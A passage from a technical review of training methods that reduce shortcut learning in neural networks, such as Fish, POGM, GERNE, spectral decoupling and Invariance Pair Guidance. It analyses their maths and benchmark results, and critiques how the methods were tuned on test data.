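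Gradient matching relies on the converse, that equal gradients lead to a model that uses the right features. Zhang and colleagues expect matching to encourage this, but their result does not prove it. The condition about small changes is also hard to meet. The two-feature model can ignore colour by setting its weight to zero, but any change to that weight brings colour back. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the best classifier that uses only shape has an average residual of 0.375, and the gradients for its colour weight have sizes 0.6 and 0.45 in the two environments. The gradients therefore differ at the solution that the methods should find. A deep network could in principle satisfy the condition by removing colour from its features in the earlier layers.

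### Results on WILDS and DomainBed

WILDS is a collection of datasets with naturally occurring environments, such as hospitals or countries. Shi and colleagues tested Fish on six of them in 2021. The table compares Fish with the benchmark's published results for ordinary training and for the best other method they list. The figures are a correlation for PovertyMap, a score that gives every species equal weight for iWildCam, and percentages for the other datasets.

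| Dataset | Task | Measure | Fish | ERM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PovertyMap | wealth from satellite images | correlation | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Camelyon17 | tumours in tissue from different hospitals | average accuracy | 74.7 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| FMoW | land use from satellite images | worst-region accuracy | 34.6 | 32.8 | 33.5 |
| CivilComments | toxic comments | worst-group accuracy | 72.8 | 56.0 | 69.1 |
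| iWildCam | animals in camera-trap photographs | macro F1 | 22.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
| Amazon | star ratings of reviews | accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 53.3 | 53.8 | 53.5 |

Fish led on four datasets. Shi and colleagues describe it as similar to the best method on the other two, iWildCam and Amazon, but it was almost 11 points behind on iWildCam. They suggest that methods of this kind perform poorly when there are many environments. iWildCam has 324 camera locations, and Amazon has 7,676 reviewers.

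The large gain on CivilComments probably does not come from gradient matching alone. Fish's environments there were 16 combinations of demographic group and toxicity label, and each inner step used a batch from one of them. Giving rare combinations their own batches also rebalances the data. The random-grouping check would have helped separate the two effects, but Shi and colleagues did not report it for this dataset.

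Fish's lead on Camelyon17 is also uncertain. Fish started from a partly trained network, and its accuracy depended heavily on when the initial training stopped. In a separate comparison, it scored 79.1% after initial training on 10% of the data, 64.6% after 50%, and 63.5% after full training. This 15-point range is much larger than Fish's lead over ordinary training, which itself varied by about 12 points across repeated runs.

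DomainBed tests training methods on seven image datasets. For each dataset, it trains on all environments but one, tests on the one left out, and averages the results over every choice of left-out environment. Across the datasets, Fish averaged 67.1%, ordinary training 67.0%, and the best method, which matches the statistics of features across environments, 67.2%. Fish did better than ordinary training on DomainNet, a collection of photographs, sketches and paintings (42.7% against 41.2%), but worse on TerraIncognita, another set of camera-trap photographs (45.1% against 47.2%). On the two-class Colored MNIST, it did no better than ordinary training (51.6% against 52.0%), as the inner product of 0.73 would suggest. A perfect shape classifier would score 75% there.

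The random-grouping check also gave less clear results on photographs than on coloured shapes. Grouping by environment improved accuracy by 2.1 points on OfficeHome, which contains everyday objects in four visual styles, and by 1.6 points on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. On VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, random groups did just as well (77.7% against 77.6%).

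### Fluctuating directions and Pareto gradient matching

Fish takes its inner steps in sequence, so each step starts from weights that the previous environment's step has already changed. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*, examined whether the resulting update agrees with all the environments. In each round, they also trained a separate copy of the network on each environment and measured the angle between each copy's movement and Fish's. On Colored MNIST and PACS, these angles fluctuated considerably from round to round. The angles for different environments were also less correlated than under ordinary training, so Fish sometimes moved towards one environment and away from another.

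Shi and colleagues found that Fish increases or maintains the alignment between environments' gradients, whereas ordinary updates often reduce it. This is compatible with Do and colleagues' finding because the two studies measured different angles. Shi and colleagues compared the environments' gradients with each other, while Do and colleagues compared them with the update that Fish makes. The gradients can be better aligned on average while individual updates still favour one environment.

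The method that Do and colleagues propose, Pareto Optimality Gradient Matching (POGM), combines the environments only after training on each one separately:

1. Train a copy of the current network on each environment for a few steps and record how far each copy moved.
2. Average these movements, which gives approximately the update of ordinary training.
3. Among all updates within a fixed distance of that average, choose the one whose smallest inner product with any environment's movement is as large as possible.

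The last step protects the environment that benefits least. The method is named after Pareto optimality: a change is Pareto optimal if no other change would help one environment without hurting another. Limiting the update's distance from the average keeps it from favouring a single environment too strongly. The method only has to find one weight per environment, without computing second derivatives or comparing every pair. Do and colleagues warn that it may still run out of memory on very large models.

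For the two collections of coloured digits, this approach still favours the shortcut. The average push is (0.5, 0.7), and the environment that benefits least from it has (0.5, 0.6). Moving more in that direction increases the colour weight further. Do and colleagues argue more generally that methods based on the inner product work poorly when the training environments resemble each other and the test environment differs from them.

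### The effect of tuning on the test environment

Do and colleagues report the following DomainBed results, with settings chosen on held-out data from the test environment. The last column is the average over the seven datasets.

| Method | Colored MNIST | PACS | VLCS | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.8 | 86.7 | 77.6 | 41.3 | 68.7 |
| AND-mask | 58.6 | 86.4 | 76.4 | 37.9 | 67.5 |
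| SAND-mask | 62.3 | 85.9 | 76.2 | 32.2 | 67.2 |
| Fish | 61.8 | 85.8 | 77.8 | 43.4 | 69.1 |
| Fishr | 68.8 | 86.9 | 78.2 | 41.8 | 70.8 |
| POGM | 66.3 | 88.4 | 82.0 | 42.6 | 71.7 |

POGM has the highest average, three points above ordinary training. Fishr is best on Colored MNIST, which fits the first-step comparison above. Both masks average below ordinary training and lose the most on DomainNet. Shahtalebi and colleagues present the SAND-mask as a significant improvement on the state of the art for Colored MNIST, but in their own results under this tuning rule, Invariant Risk Minimization reaches 67.7%.

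Most of the gains disappear when methods are tuned on the training environments, which is more realistic because in practice nobody has data from the environment in which the model will later fail. Do and colleagues tried several settings of POGM with both kinds of tuning. The setting with the best average under realistic tuning averaged 70.5% when tuned on the test environment and 66.9% when tuned on the training environments, with 51.4% on Colored MNIST. Shahtalebi and colleagues, also tuning on the training environments, measured 66.6% for ordinary training, 65.5% for the AND-mask and 64.6% for the SAND-mask. Some of POGM's settings might do better with more tuning, but these results give little reason to expect an advantage over ordinary training when the test environment is unknown.

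The idea has since been applied outside image classification. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (2026), which shares the abbreviation IGA with the 2020 method, uses a gradient mask in reasoning distillation, where one model is trained on the worked reasoning of another. One of its theorems gives an upper bound on the error under new conditions that is no higher for the masked method than for ordinary training. This does not guarantee that the masked method has a lower error, because ordinary training may do much better than its bound.

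## Extrapolating from a biased batch past a less biased one

The AND-mask and Fish both fail on the two collections of digits in which 90% and 80% of the images are aligned. The average first gradients for the shape and colour weights are (0.5, 0.8) in the 90% collection and (0.5, 0.6) in the 80% collection. Subtracting the first from the second gives (0, −0.2), which is nonzero only for colour. Adding three times this difference to the less biased gradient gives (0.5, 0), which updates only the shape weight.

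Asaad and colleagues' method, Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning (GERNE), applies this arithmetic at every training step. It uses bias labels to assemble one biased batch and one less biased batch, so it doesn't need ready-made environments.

### The update and its effective mix

Both batches contain the same number of examples from each class. Within a class, the biased batch keeps the frequencies of the training data. If α is the fraction of the class that has a given value of the bias attribute, the less biased batch moves α part of the way towards an even share:

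less biased frequency = α + c × (1/A − α)

Here A is the number of values the attribute can take, and c is a constant above 0 and at most 1. For the coloured digits, A is 2, and c = 0.5 raises the conflict share from 5% to 27.5%. With c = 1, the second batch would be fully balanced.

GERNE then takes a step against the gradient

g_less + β × (g_less − g_biased)

where g_biased and g_less are the gradients on the two batches. The extrapolation factor β sets how far the update goes past the less biased gradient.

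This update can also be written as (1 + β) × g_less − β × g_biased. In expectation, each batch gradient is an average of the groups' gradients, weighted by their frequencies. The total weight of a group within its class is therefore

(1 + β) × [α + c × (1/A − α)] − β × α = α + c × (β + 1) × (1/A − α)

So the expected update equals that of one class-balanced batch with these frequencies, and c and β affect the mix only through the product c(β + 1). The table applies the formula with c = 0.5 to the 100 coloured digits at the first step, when every residual is 0.5.

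| β | c(β + 1) | Effective conflict share | Push on core weight | Push on shortcut weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 5% | 50 | 90 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 27.5% | 50 | 45 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 59% | 50 | −18 |
| 3.22 | 2.11 | 100% | 50 | −100 |

At β = 1.4 the model starts to use colour in reverse. After one step of size 0.01, it gives the correct label a probability of 0.70 on conflicting images and 0.53 on aligned ones. With an even mix, both would be 0.62.

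Overshooting makes more sense later in training. In the earlier memorisation example, the residuals had fallen to 0.2 on aligned images and 0.05 on conflicting ones. An even mix of 100 images then pushes the shortcut weight by 15 and the core weight by 12.5, so the colour shortcut strengthens again. A mix with 59% conflicting images reduces the shortcut push to 10.5, and an 80% mix, or β = 2.33, reduces it to zero. But this β is too strong at the start of training, when an 80% mix would push the shortcut weight by −60. GA avoids this by recomputing its ratio at every step. Asaad and colleagues keep β fixed during training and leave adjusting it dynamically to future work.

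They also argue that raising β past the even mix reduces the loss of the worst group, since the rarest group then gets the most weight. This works if the rarest group is also the one with the highest loss. The formula uses only group frequencies, so it gives two equally rare groups the same weight even if one is harder.

### Limits on β

No group can make up less than 0% or more than 100% of a class, which limits β. The lowest useful value is −1, where the mix is that of the training data. As β grows, the share of every over-represented group shrinks, and the most common one reaches zero first. If α_max is its frequency in the training data, the upper limit is

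β_max = α_max ÷ [c × (α_max − 1/A)] − 1

For the coloured digits, the limit is 0.95 ÷ (0.5 × 0.45) − 1 = 3.22. Beyond the limit, the aligned images have a negative weight, so training pushes their loss up. Cross-entropy has no maximum, and Asaad and colleagues report that training diverges.

On the ten-colour MNIST with a 0.5% conflict share, the limit on β is only 1.22 when c = 0.5. Asaad and colleagues point out that a smaller c allows a wider range of β. This makes β easier to set but doesn't widen the range of mixes, because the mix depends on c(β + 1).

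### ERM and resampling as special cases

Two familiar methods are special cases of the formula. With β = −1, the less biased gradient cancels and GERNE becomes ordinary training on class-balanced batches. With c = 1 and β = 0, it becomes resampling with every group equally frequent. Any other setting with c(β + 1) = 1, such as c = 0.5 and β = 1, is equal to resampling in expectation and differs only in variance.

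That difference can be large. If the two batches are independent and every example's gradient is equally noisy, the variance of the update is proportional to

(1 + β)² + β²

This is 1 for plain resampling, 5 for c = 0.5 and β = 1, and 25 for c = 0.25 and β = 3, even though all three have the same mix. The last two also process twice as many examples per step. If the batches share examples, some of the noise cancels.

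Asaad and colleagues suggest that the noise may help the network escape sharp minima, solutions where a small change in the parameters raises the loss steeply. Some research links these to poor generalisation. They compare GERNE with a method that draws a single batch and weights its groups to get the same expected loss. If the network has memorised the conflicting images, almost all the remaining noise comes from the aligned ones. The single-batch method's noise then disappears as β approaches its limit, because its weight on the aligned images goes to zero. GERNE stays noisy because it subtracts one noisy estimate of the aligned loss from another.

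The derivation shows that GERNE is noisier in this situation, but not that the noise improves accuracy. Asaad and colleagues did not train the single-batch method to test whether it does.

### What extrapolation adds

The most informative baseline is resampling, which Asaad and colleagues ran in their own code by setting c = 1 and β = 0 in GERNE. Both methods used true bias labels. Scores are unbiased accuracy, except on bFFHQ, where they are accuracy on bias-conflicting images only.

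| Dataset | Conflict share | Resampling | GERNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 77.68 | 77.79 |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 91.98 | 92.16 |
| Corrupted CIFAR10 | 0.5% | 45.10 | 45.34 |
| Corrupted CIFAR10 | 1% | 50.08 | 50.84 |
| Corrupted CIFAR10 | 5% | 62.16 | 62.40 |
| bFFHQ | 0.5% | 72.13 | 85.20 |

On Colored MNIST the gain is at most 0.2 points, and at the 0.5% share the standard deviation over three runs is about 0.9. The gain is at most 0.8 points on Corrupted CIFAR10, but it is 13 points on bFFHQ.

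Asaad and colleagues attribute the advantage to the network still learning the easy shortcut first when trained on evenly mixed batches. That doesn't explain the pattern, because colour is also an easy shortcut, and extrapolation adds almost nothing when colour is the bias.

A likelier reason is the number of attribute values. With ten colours, an even mix already makes 90% of each batch conflicting, so GERNE can only raise the share from there towards 100%. With the two genders in bFFHQ, an even mix is 50% conflicting, so GERNE can raise the share much further. bFFHQ also has only about 96 conflicting training images, which a network can easily memorise. Under the two-feature model, a conflicting share above 50% should help in that case.

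The bFFHQ comparison measures accuracy only on conflicting images, so shifting the mix towards them can raise the score even if accuracy on aligned images falls. Resampling could shift the mix too, for example by drawing 80% of each batch from the conflicting group. Comparing against resampling with a tuned mix would show whether the gain comes from extrapolation or only from the choice of mix.

An ablation on Colored MNIST with a 0.5% conflict share varied β while keeping c at 0.5. By the formula above, the four settings have these effective conflict shares:

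| β | Effective conflict share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5% | accurate on aligned images, poor on conflicting ones |
| 0 | 45% | better on conflicting images and on the unbiased test set |
| 1 | 90% | better still |
| 1.2 | 99% | accuracy fluctuates more during training |

The network classified nearly all the conflicting training images correctly with β at 0 and at 1, but it generalised better at 1. Asaad and colleagues conclude that training should steer away from the shortcut early, before the network overfits the conflicting images. This agrees with the experiments on the order of training for GA. But β = 1 is the even mix here, so the result supports balancing the groups and doesn't show that going past an even mix helps.

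### Pseudo-groups in place of bias labels

Without bias labels, GERNE cannot assemble the less biased batch directly. It first trains a biased auxiliary model on class-balanced batches, with a stronger weight penalty and a learning rate ten times lower than the main model's. It then ranks the training examples within each class by the probability the auxiliary model gives the correct label. The lowest-ranked fraction t of each class forms one pseudo-group, which should contain mostly conflicting examples, and the rest form the other. GERNE treats these two pseudo-groups as the values of the bias attribute, so the number of values, A, is always 2.

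Errors in the pseudo-groups limit what sampling can do. Suppose 40% of the flagged images really conflict, along with 2% of the rest. Drawing only flagged images would give a conflict share of 40%, the highest that any sampling of the two pseudo-groups could reach. Asaad and colleagues proved that GERNE can exceed that share if β is set past its usual limit. To reach 50% in this example, it would weight the flagged group by 1.26 and the rest by −0.26.

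However, the proof covers only the proportions of the true groups, not which images represent them. The negative weight falls mostly on easy aligned images, so the update increases their loss, while the harder aligned images in the flagged group get extra weight. The result can therefore differ a lot from training on a truly balanced batch.

Asaad and colleagues varied t on Colored MNIST with a 0.5% conflict share, retuning β each time. Of the 55,000 training images, 249 were conflicting. With t at 0.05%, GERNE flagged about 28 images, all of them conflicting, and still reached about 70% accuracy. Slightly larger values of t made the flagged set more varied at nearly the same precision, and the best β fell. At t = 1%, GERNE flagged about 550 images, so even a perfect ranking could have reached only 45% precision. The actual precision was below 40%, and the best β rose again.

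Without the labels, GERNE performed slightly worse on Colored MNIST, and the drop was larger on the other two datasets. The next table gives results at a conflict share of 0.5%, using the same measures as before.

| Dataset | GERNE with labels | GERNE without training labels | Best other method without training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 77.8 | 77.3 | 71.3 (logit correction) |
| Corrupted CIFAR10 | 45.3 | 39.9 | 38.9 (DeNetDM) |
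| bFFHQ | 85.2 | 76.8 | 75.7 (DeNetDM) |

*Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposes another way to balance the groups. A biased model estimates how often each class occurs with the image's bias attribute, and the method adds the logarithm of that frequency to the class's logit during training. If 95% of the red digits are zeros and 5% are ones, the logit for "zero" gets ln 19 = 2.94 more than the logit for "one". An untrained model then gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on aligned images and 0.05 on conflicting ones. Over 100 red images, the residuals add up to 95 × 0.05 = 4.75 for the aligned group and 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 for the conflicting group, so the groups are balanced at the first step without any weights.

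GERNE's six-point lead over logit correction on Colored MNIST may be partly due to the training set-up. Asaad and colleagues trained with gradient descent, momentum and a weight penalty, but took most of their baselines from Liu and colleagues, who used the Adam optimiser. Their own resampling run scored 77.7%, while the result they borrowed for Group DRO, which uses true labels and gives more weight to groups with larger losses, was 63.1%. Both methods use the same labels, so such a wide gap suggests that the set-up matters. The figure they copied for ordinary training on Corrupted CIFAR10 with a 1% share is also wrong (28.52% instead of 25.82%), but this doesn't affect GERNE's ranking.

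### Worst-group accuracy at three levels of labelling

Asaad and colleagues tested GERNE on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments with bias labels for both training and validation data, with bias labels for validation data only, and with no bias labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Bias labels | Dataset | ERM | Resampling | Best competing method | GERNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | Waterbirds | 69.1 | 77.7 | 91.0 (DFR) | 90.20 |
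| Training and validation | CelebA | 62.6 | 87.4 | 90.4 (DFR) | 91.98 |
| Training and validation | CivilComments | 63.7 | 73.3 | 73.7 (LISA) | 74.65 |
| Validation only | Waterbirds | 69.1 | 70.0 | 89.0 (DFR) | 90.21 |
| Validation only | CelebA | 57.6 | 82.2 | 88.8 (Correct-n-Contrast) | 86.28 |
| Validation only | CivilComments | 63.2 | 68.2 | 69.9 (reweighting) | 71.00 |
| Neither | Waterbirds | 69.1 | 70.0 | 89.0 (DFR) | 89.88 |
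| Neither | CelebA | 57.6 | 74.1 | 74.1 (resampling) | 74.24 |
| Neither | CivilComments | 63.2 | 61.0 | 68.6 (square-root reweighting) | 63.10 |

DFR trains a network normally and then retrains its last layer on balanced validation data. LISA trains on blends of examples from the same or different groups, and Correct-n-Contrast uses contrastive learning.

GERNE's accuracy on CelebA falls from 91.98% to 86.28% when pseudo-groups replace the true training groups, and to 74.24% when the validation group labels are also unavailable. Without those labels, Asaad and colleagues chose settings by the lower of the two class accuracies. Most blond people in the CelebA validation set are women, so a model can score well on the blond class while misclassifying blond men. The Waterbirds validation set is balanced within each class, and GERNE's accuracy there barely changes. DFR drops by a similar amount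 on CelebA, from 86.3% to 73.7%, so the problem is not specific to GERNE.

Without bias labels, GERNE's lead over resampling on CelebA is 0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 2.5. On CivilComments, GERNE does no better than ordinary training.

Most of the baselines come from *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 20 training methods. Yang and colleagues tried 16 random settings for each method, selected the best on validation data and repeated it with three random seeds. When labels were available throughout, Asaad and colleagues instead selected GERNE's settings by worst-group accuracy on the *test* set. Yang and colleagues call such a choice an oracle, because nobody can make it in practice.

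Another CelebA experiment gives some idea of how much this could matter. Asaad and colleagues trained GERNE only on the validation set (19,867 images). It reached 90.97% when tuned on the test set and 88.63% when tuned on held-out parts of the validation set. The second figure is lower partly because each run trained on only two thirds of the images. Even so, the 2.3-point gap is larger than GERNE's leads with full labels on CelebA (1.6 points) and CivilComments (1.0 point), so neither lead is secure.

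The comparison without training labels has a different weakness. In that setting, the group-balancing methods of Yang and colleagues balance only the classes, while GERNE also has pseudo-groups, so its 20-point lead over resampling on Waterbirds may come largely from the pseudo-groups. Running resampling on the same pseudo-groups would separate their effect from that of the rest of GERNE's method.

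The table also leaves out logit correction, although the baselines for the other datasets include it. Liu and colleagues reported that, without training labels, it reached 90.5% on Waterbirds (slightly better than GERNE), 88.1% on CelebA (nearly two points better) and 70.3% on CivilComments (slightly worse).

### Tissue size as a shortcut in tumour images

GERNE's developers later applied it to tumour classification in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Patch-wise Tumor Classification on High-Resolution Multimodal Images* (Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler, 2025). They used microscope images several thousand pixels wide that combine three imaging techniques. They cut the images into patches and labelled a patch as tumour if at least one pixel showed tumour tissue.

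This labelling rule creates a shortcut, because patches with tumours tend to be full of tissue, while patches without them are mostly black background. An ordinary network made more mistakes on tumour patches with little tumour tissue and on healthy patches with a lot of tissue. To form groups for GERNE, the researchers split the patches by how much of their area was tissue, with a cut-off of either 10% or 3%.

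The only baseline was ordinary training of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The researchers selected its settings on validation data, once by average class accuracy and once by worst-group accuracy. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average class accuracy, over three runs.

| Method | Selected by | 10% cut-off | 3% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | average class accuracy | 63.8 / 93.5 | 48.9 / 93.5 |
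| ERM | worst-group accuracy | 73.5 / 92.3 | 69.5 / 92.9 |
| GERNE | worst-group accuracy | 80.9 / 90.9 | 76.4 / 88.6 |

GERNE improved worst-group accuracy by about seven points over ordinary training selected in the same way. It lowered average class accuracy by 1.4 points at the 10% cut-off and 4.3 points at the 3% cut-off. Changing only the selection method for the ordinary network improved worst-group accuracy more than GERNE did, by 10 points at one cut-off and 21 at the other.

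The study has no resampling baseline, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from extrapolation and how much from balancing the groups. Unlike a shortcut such as background colour, tissue size also limits how much tumour a patch can contain. At the 3% cut-off, every tumour patch in the low-tissue group has tumour on less than 3% of its area. These patches would be hard to classify even for a network that ignored tissue size, so some of the remaining errors may be unrelated to the shortcut.

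## Training sets with no bias-conflicting examples

Every method so far needs data in which the shortcut sometimes fails. GA still worked with 30 conflicting images, but Zhao and colleagues describe it as not applicable when there are none. GERNE has the same problem, since it cannot draw a less biased batch without conflicting images.

### Why balancing has nothing to work with

Suppose all 100 coloured digits in the two-feature model are aligned, so that both features always have the sign of the label. The first pushes are

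core: 100 × 0.5 × 1 = 50

colour: 100 × 0.5 × 2 = 100

Giving an image more weight, or sampling it more often, multiplies its gradients for the colour and shape weights by the same factor. The colour weight therefore grows twice as fast as the shape weight under any weighting or sampling scheme. Because the colour feature is also twice as large, colour contributes four times as much as shape to the model's score, so the model misclassifies every green zero, where the two conflict.

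More training would not help, because many rules fit the data equally well. A model with a core weight of 2.5 and a colour weight of 0 uses only shape, while one with a core weight of 0 and a colour weight of 1.25 uses only colour. Each training image gets the same probability from both models, so their training losses are identical.

Waterbirds-100, a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird is on its usual background, has the same ambiguity in photographs. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) reports results for two tasks on this dataset, naming the bird and naming the background. The training labels are the same for both tasks, so no method that uses only the training images and labels can determine which task is intended. The correct answers differ on conflicting test images, and ordinary training has a worst-group accuracy of 37.9% for birds and 62.7%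 for backgrounds.

When a training set has no bias-conflicting examples, a remedy must use other information or a prior preference for some kinds of features. Spectral decoupling discourages the network from relying too heavily on the features it learns first. Invariance Pair Guidance uses pairs of inputs that show what the model should ignore, and GRASP assumes that the unwanted attribute dominates the weight change during fine-tuning. All three steer the gradient without comparing the gradients of aligned and conflicting training examples.

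### Gradient starvation

Once a network can classify an example using one feature, the example's residual is small, so it contributes little to the gradient for learning any other feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation", in a setting where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues extended the analysis to features of different strengths.

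The effect appears after one step in the two-feature model. With a step size of 0.01, the core weight becomes 0.5 and the colour weight 1.0, which lowers every residual to 0.08. The total gradient on the core weight falls from 50 to 7.6. If the images had no colour, the residuals would be 0.38 after the same step and the gradient would be 38, so colour removes four fifths of the gradient that the core weight would otherwise receive.

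Formally, one feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the trained model's response to the second. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens in a very wide network with two classes and two slightly coupled features of unequal strength.

### Spectral decoupling

The remedy that Pezeshki and colleagues propose, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large parameters with a penalty on large logits. For two classes, coded as y = +1 and y = −1, the loss is

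Σ log(1 + exp(−y × logit)) + (λ/2) × Σ logit²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the correct label. With the penalty, there is a best level of confidence for each example. At λ = 0.1, this is a logit of 1.63 in the correct direction, or a probability of 0.84.

Partway through training, a network can improve on a badly classified example by relying more on a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. Relying more on the old feature also makes the network more confident on the examples it already classifies well, which raises the penalty. The penalty therefore favours learning the new feature.

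This works perfectly in the two-feature model if even a few coloured digits conflict, because all images can reach the best logit at once only when the core weight is 1.63 and the colour weight is zero. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* proves a related result for its linear task. When there are more examples than features, a classifier that gives every training example the same margin (the score multiplied by the label) uses only the core feature. Ordinary training allows unequal margins, so the model can combine the shortcut with memorised noise.

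This argument fails without conflicting images, because colour is then a multiple of the label and a colour-only classifier therefore also gives every image the same margin. The penalty reduces the updates to both weights by the same factor, and training ends with a core weight of 0.33 and a colour weight of 0.65. The model still misclassifies every green zero, though with less confidence.

Real features rarely occur in such exact proportion, so the penalty may have some effect on real data. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a small network on two crescents of points separated by a gap, so the horizontal coordinate alone could classify every training point. The network used only that coordinate, and neither dropout nor a weight penalty changed this. Spectral decoupling produced a curved boundary that used both coordinates, likely because the horizontal coordinate is a weak signal for points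 near the gap and relying on it alone gives unequal margins.

The image experiments with spectral decoupling do include conflicting examples. On the two-class Colored MNIST, the method reached 68.4% accuracy without needing separate environments, compared with 23.7% for ordinary training and 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. The network still learned colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the reversed colours, its accuracy was 9.4%, the same as under ordinary training. But it was less confident in those predictions, so shape could outweigh colour when both were present.

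On CelebA, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. This experiment used a variant that penalises the logit's distance from a target value, with a separate target and penalty strength for each class.

Zhao and colleagues found almost no benefit. Each cell in the table gives unbiased accuracy at the best epoch and then at the last.

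| Dataset and conflict share | ERM | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-colour MNIST, 5% | 85.7 / 85.3 | 86.7 / 86.3 |
| Ten-colour MNIST, 0.5% | 45.4 / 43.2 | 42.4 / 39.9 |
| Corrupted CIFAR10, first version, 5% | 44.9 / 42.6 | 43.1 / 40.5 |
| Waterbirds, 5% | 77.1 / 75.7 | 76.8 / 76.0 |
| CelebA, 1% | 77.4 / 71.0 | 77.8 / 70.6 |

Tuning may explain much of the disagreement. Pezeshki and colleagues tuned their Colored MNIST runs on the test environment and chose the four CelebA settings that gave the highest worst-group accuracy. Zhao and colleagues used the original penalty and note that its best strength is hard to find and may vary widely between datasets. Spectral decoupling may therefore work well mainly when researchers can tune it on data where the shortcut fails.

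Zhao and colleagues still suggest methods like spectral decoupling for training sets with no bias-conflicting examples. Neither paper tests spectral decoupling on an image dataset of that kind, and the two-feature model gives little reason to expect it to be enough.

### Corrective gradients from pairs of inputs

Surner and colleagues' Invariance Pair Guidance (IPG) supplies the missing information through pairs of inputs that belong to the same class and differ only in the bias attribute, such as the same handwritten zero in red and in green. If the model responds differently to the two, it must be using colour.

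In the two-feature model, shape contributes the same amount to the score of both zeros, while colour contributes twice its weight to one and minus twice its weight to the other. The distance between the two sets of contributions is

4 × |colour weight|

Reducing this distance shrinks the colour weight and leaves the core weight alone.

A deep network has no separate weight for colour, so IPG compares contributions in the network's last layer, where each contribution is a feature's value multiplied by its weight for a class. The corrective loss is the average distance between the contributions for the two members of a pair, plus a term that keeps images of different classes at least a set distance apart. Without that term, the network could reduce the loss to zero by treating all images alike.

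Each training iteration has two steps:

1. Move the parameters against the gradient of the corrective loss.
2. Compute the ordinary gradient at the new parameters, rescale it and take another step.

The rescaling depends on the fraction of pairs for which the model predicts different classes for the two members. If this fraction is at least τ, IPG sets the length of the ordinary gradient to α times that of the corrective gradient, where α is below 1. Otherwise, it only caps the ordinary gradient at twice the corrective gradient's length.

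With α = 0.1, the average first push falls from 0.5 to 0.18 on the core weight and from 1.0 to 0.36 on the colour weight. The corrective push on the colour weight has size 4 whenever that weight is not zero. The core weight therefore grows steadily while the colour weight stays close to zero.

Surner and colleagues proved that, with a small enough step size, the corrective loss falls at every step where the model violates the condition on τ. Even an ordinary gradient that points directly against the correction is too short to cancel it. The proof assumes a smooth, convex loss, so it does not cover deep networks in general.

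Without the rescaling, training with the ordinary and pair losses gave 10.2% accuracy on the two-class Colored MNIST, compared with 72.8% for IPG. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100 was 33.1%, compared with 86.3% for IPG. A larger fixed weight on the pair loss might have narrowed these gaps. Switching between the two kinds of rescaling contributed little on these datasets because the final settings had τ = 0, which keeps the ordinary gradient shorter than the corrective one throughout training.

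### Results and costs of the pairs

Waterbirds-100 is the main test of IPG with missing groups. Surner and colleagues made 124 pairs by pasting training birds onto the opposite background. When the task was to name the background, they kept the background and changed the bird. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Extra information | Naming the bird | Naming the background |
|---|---|---|---|
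| ERM | none | 37.9 | 62.7 |
| EPG, best variant | boxes around the relevant object | 56.1 | 63.9 |
| GALS | a description in words | 56.7 | 72.9 |
| IPG | 124 pairs | 86.3 | 86.7 |

EPG and GALS are designed to direct the network's attention to the right part of the image. The pairs provide more specific supervision because they show exactly which change should not affect the prediction.

A waterbird pasted onto land, with its class known, is a bias-conflicting example, which the original training set lacks. Adding 124 such images to the training set would raise the conflict share to about 2.5%, and resampling or GA could then use them. Surner and colleagues do not report results for this alternative, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the corrective gradient and how much from the new images.

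IPG needs few pairs when they are accurate. On Waterbirds-100, it reached 83.9% with 40 pairs and 87.0% with 1,208. On Colored MNIST, it reached 67.6% with 40 pairs and 72.8% with 1,208, close to the 73.1% of a network trained on grey images.

Pair quality matters more. When Surner and colleagues paired different images of the same digit at random, accuracy on Colored MNIST fell to 62.6%. Using a network trained on grey images to choose similar-looking pairs raised it to 67.2%. Both results are far above the 16.1% from ordinary training, but below the accuracy from pairing each image with a recoloured copy of itself.

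On CelebA, which does contain some conflicting examples, making good pairs was harder. Surner and colleagues used an image-editing model to change a person's apparent gender while keeping the hair colour. They discarded edits that also changed the hair colour, failed to change the gender, or altered the pose or skin tone. IPG raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8% to 74.7%, but Just Train Twice reached 81.1% without any pairs. IPG's results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points over ten runs.

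Training takes about three times as much computation as usual when each batch of ordinary images comes with an equal number of pairs. Using a quarter as many pairs lowers this to about 1.5 times and barely changes accuracy. Tuning requires further computation, and Surner and colleagues ran 100 trials per dataset. They tuned with worst-group validation accuracy on Waterbirds-100 and CelebA and with held-out data from the test environment on Colored MNIST, so their experiments still used information about the bias, even though the method can train without bias-conflicting examples.

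### Removing a direction while fine-tuning a language model

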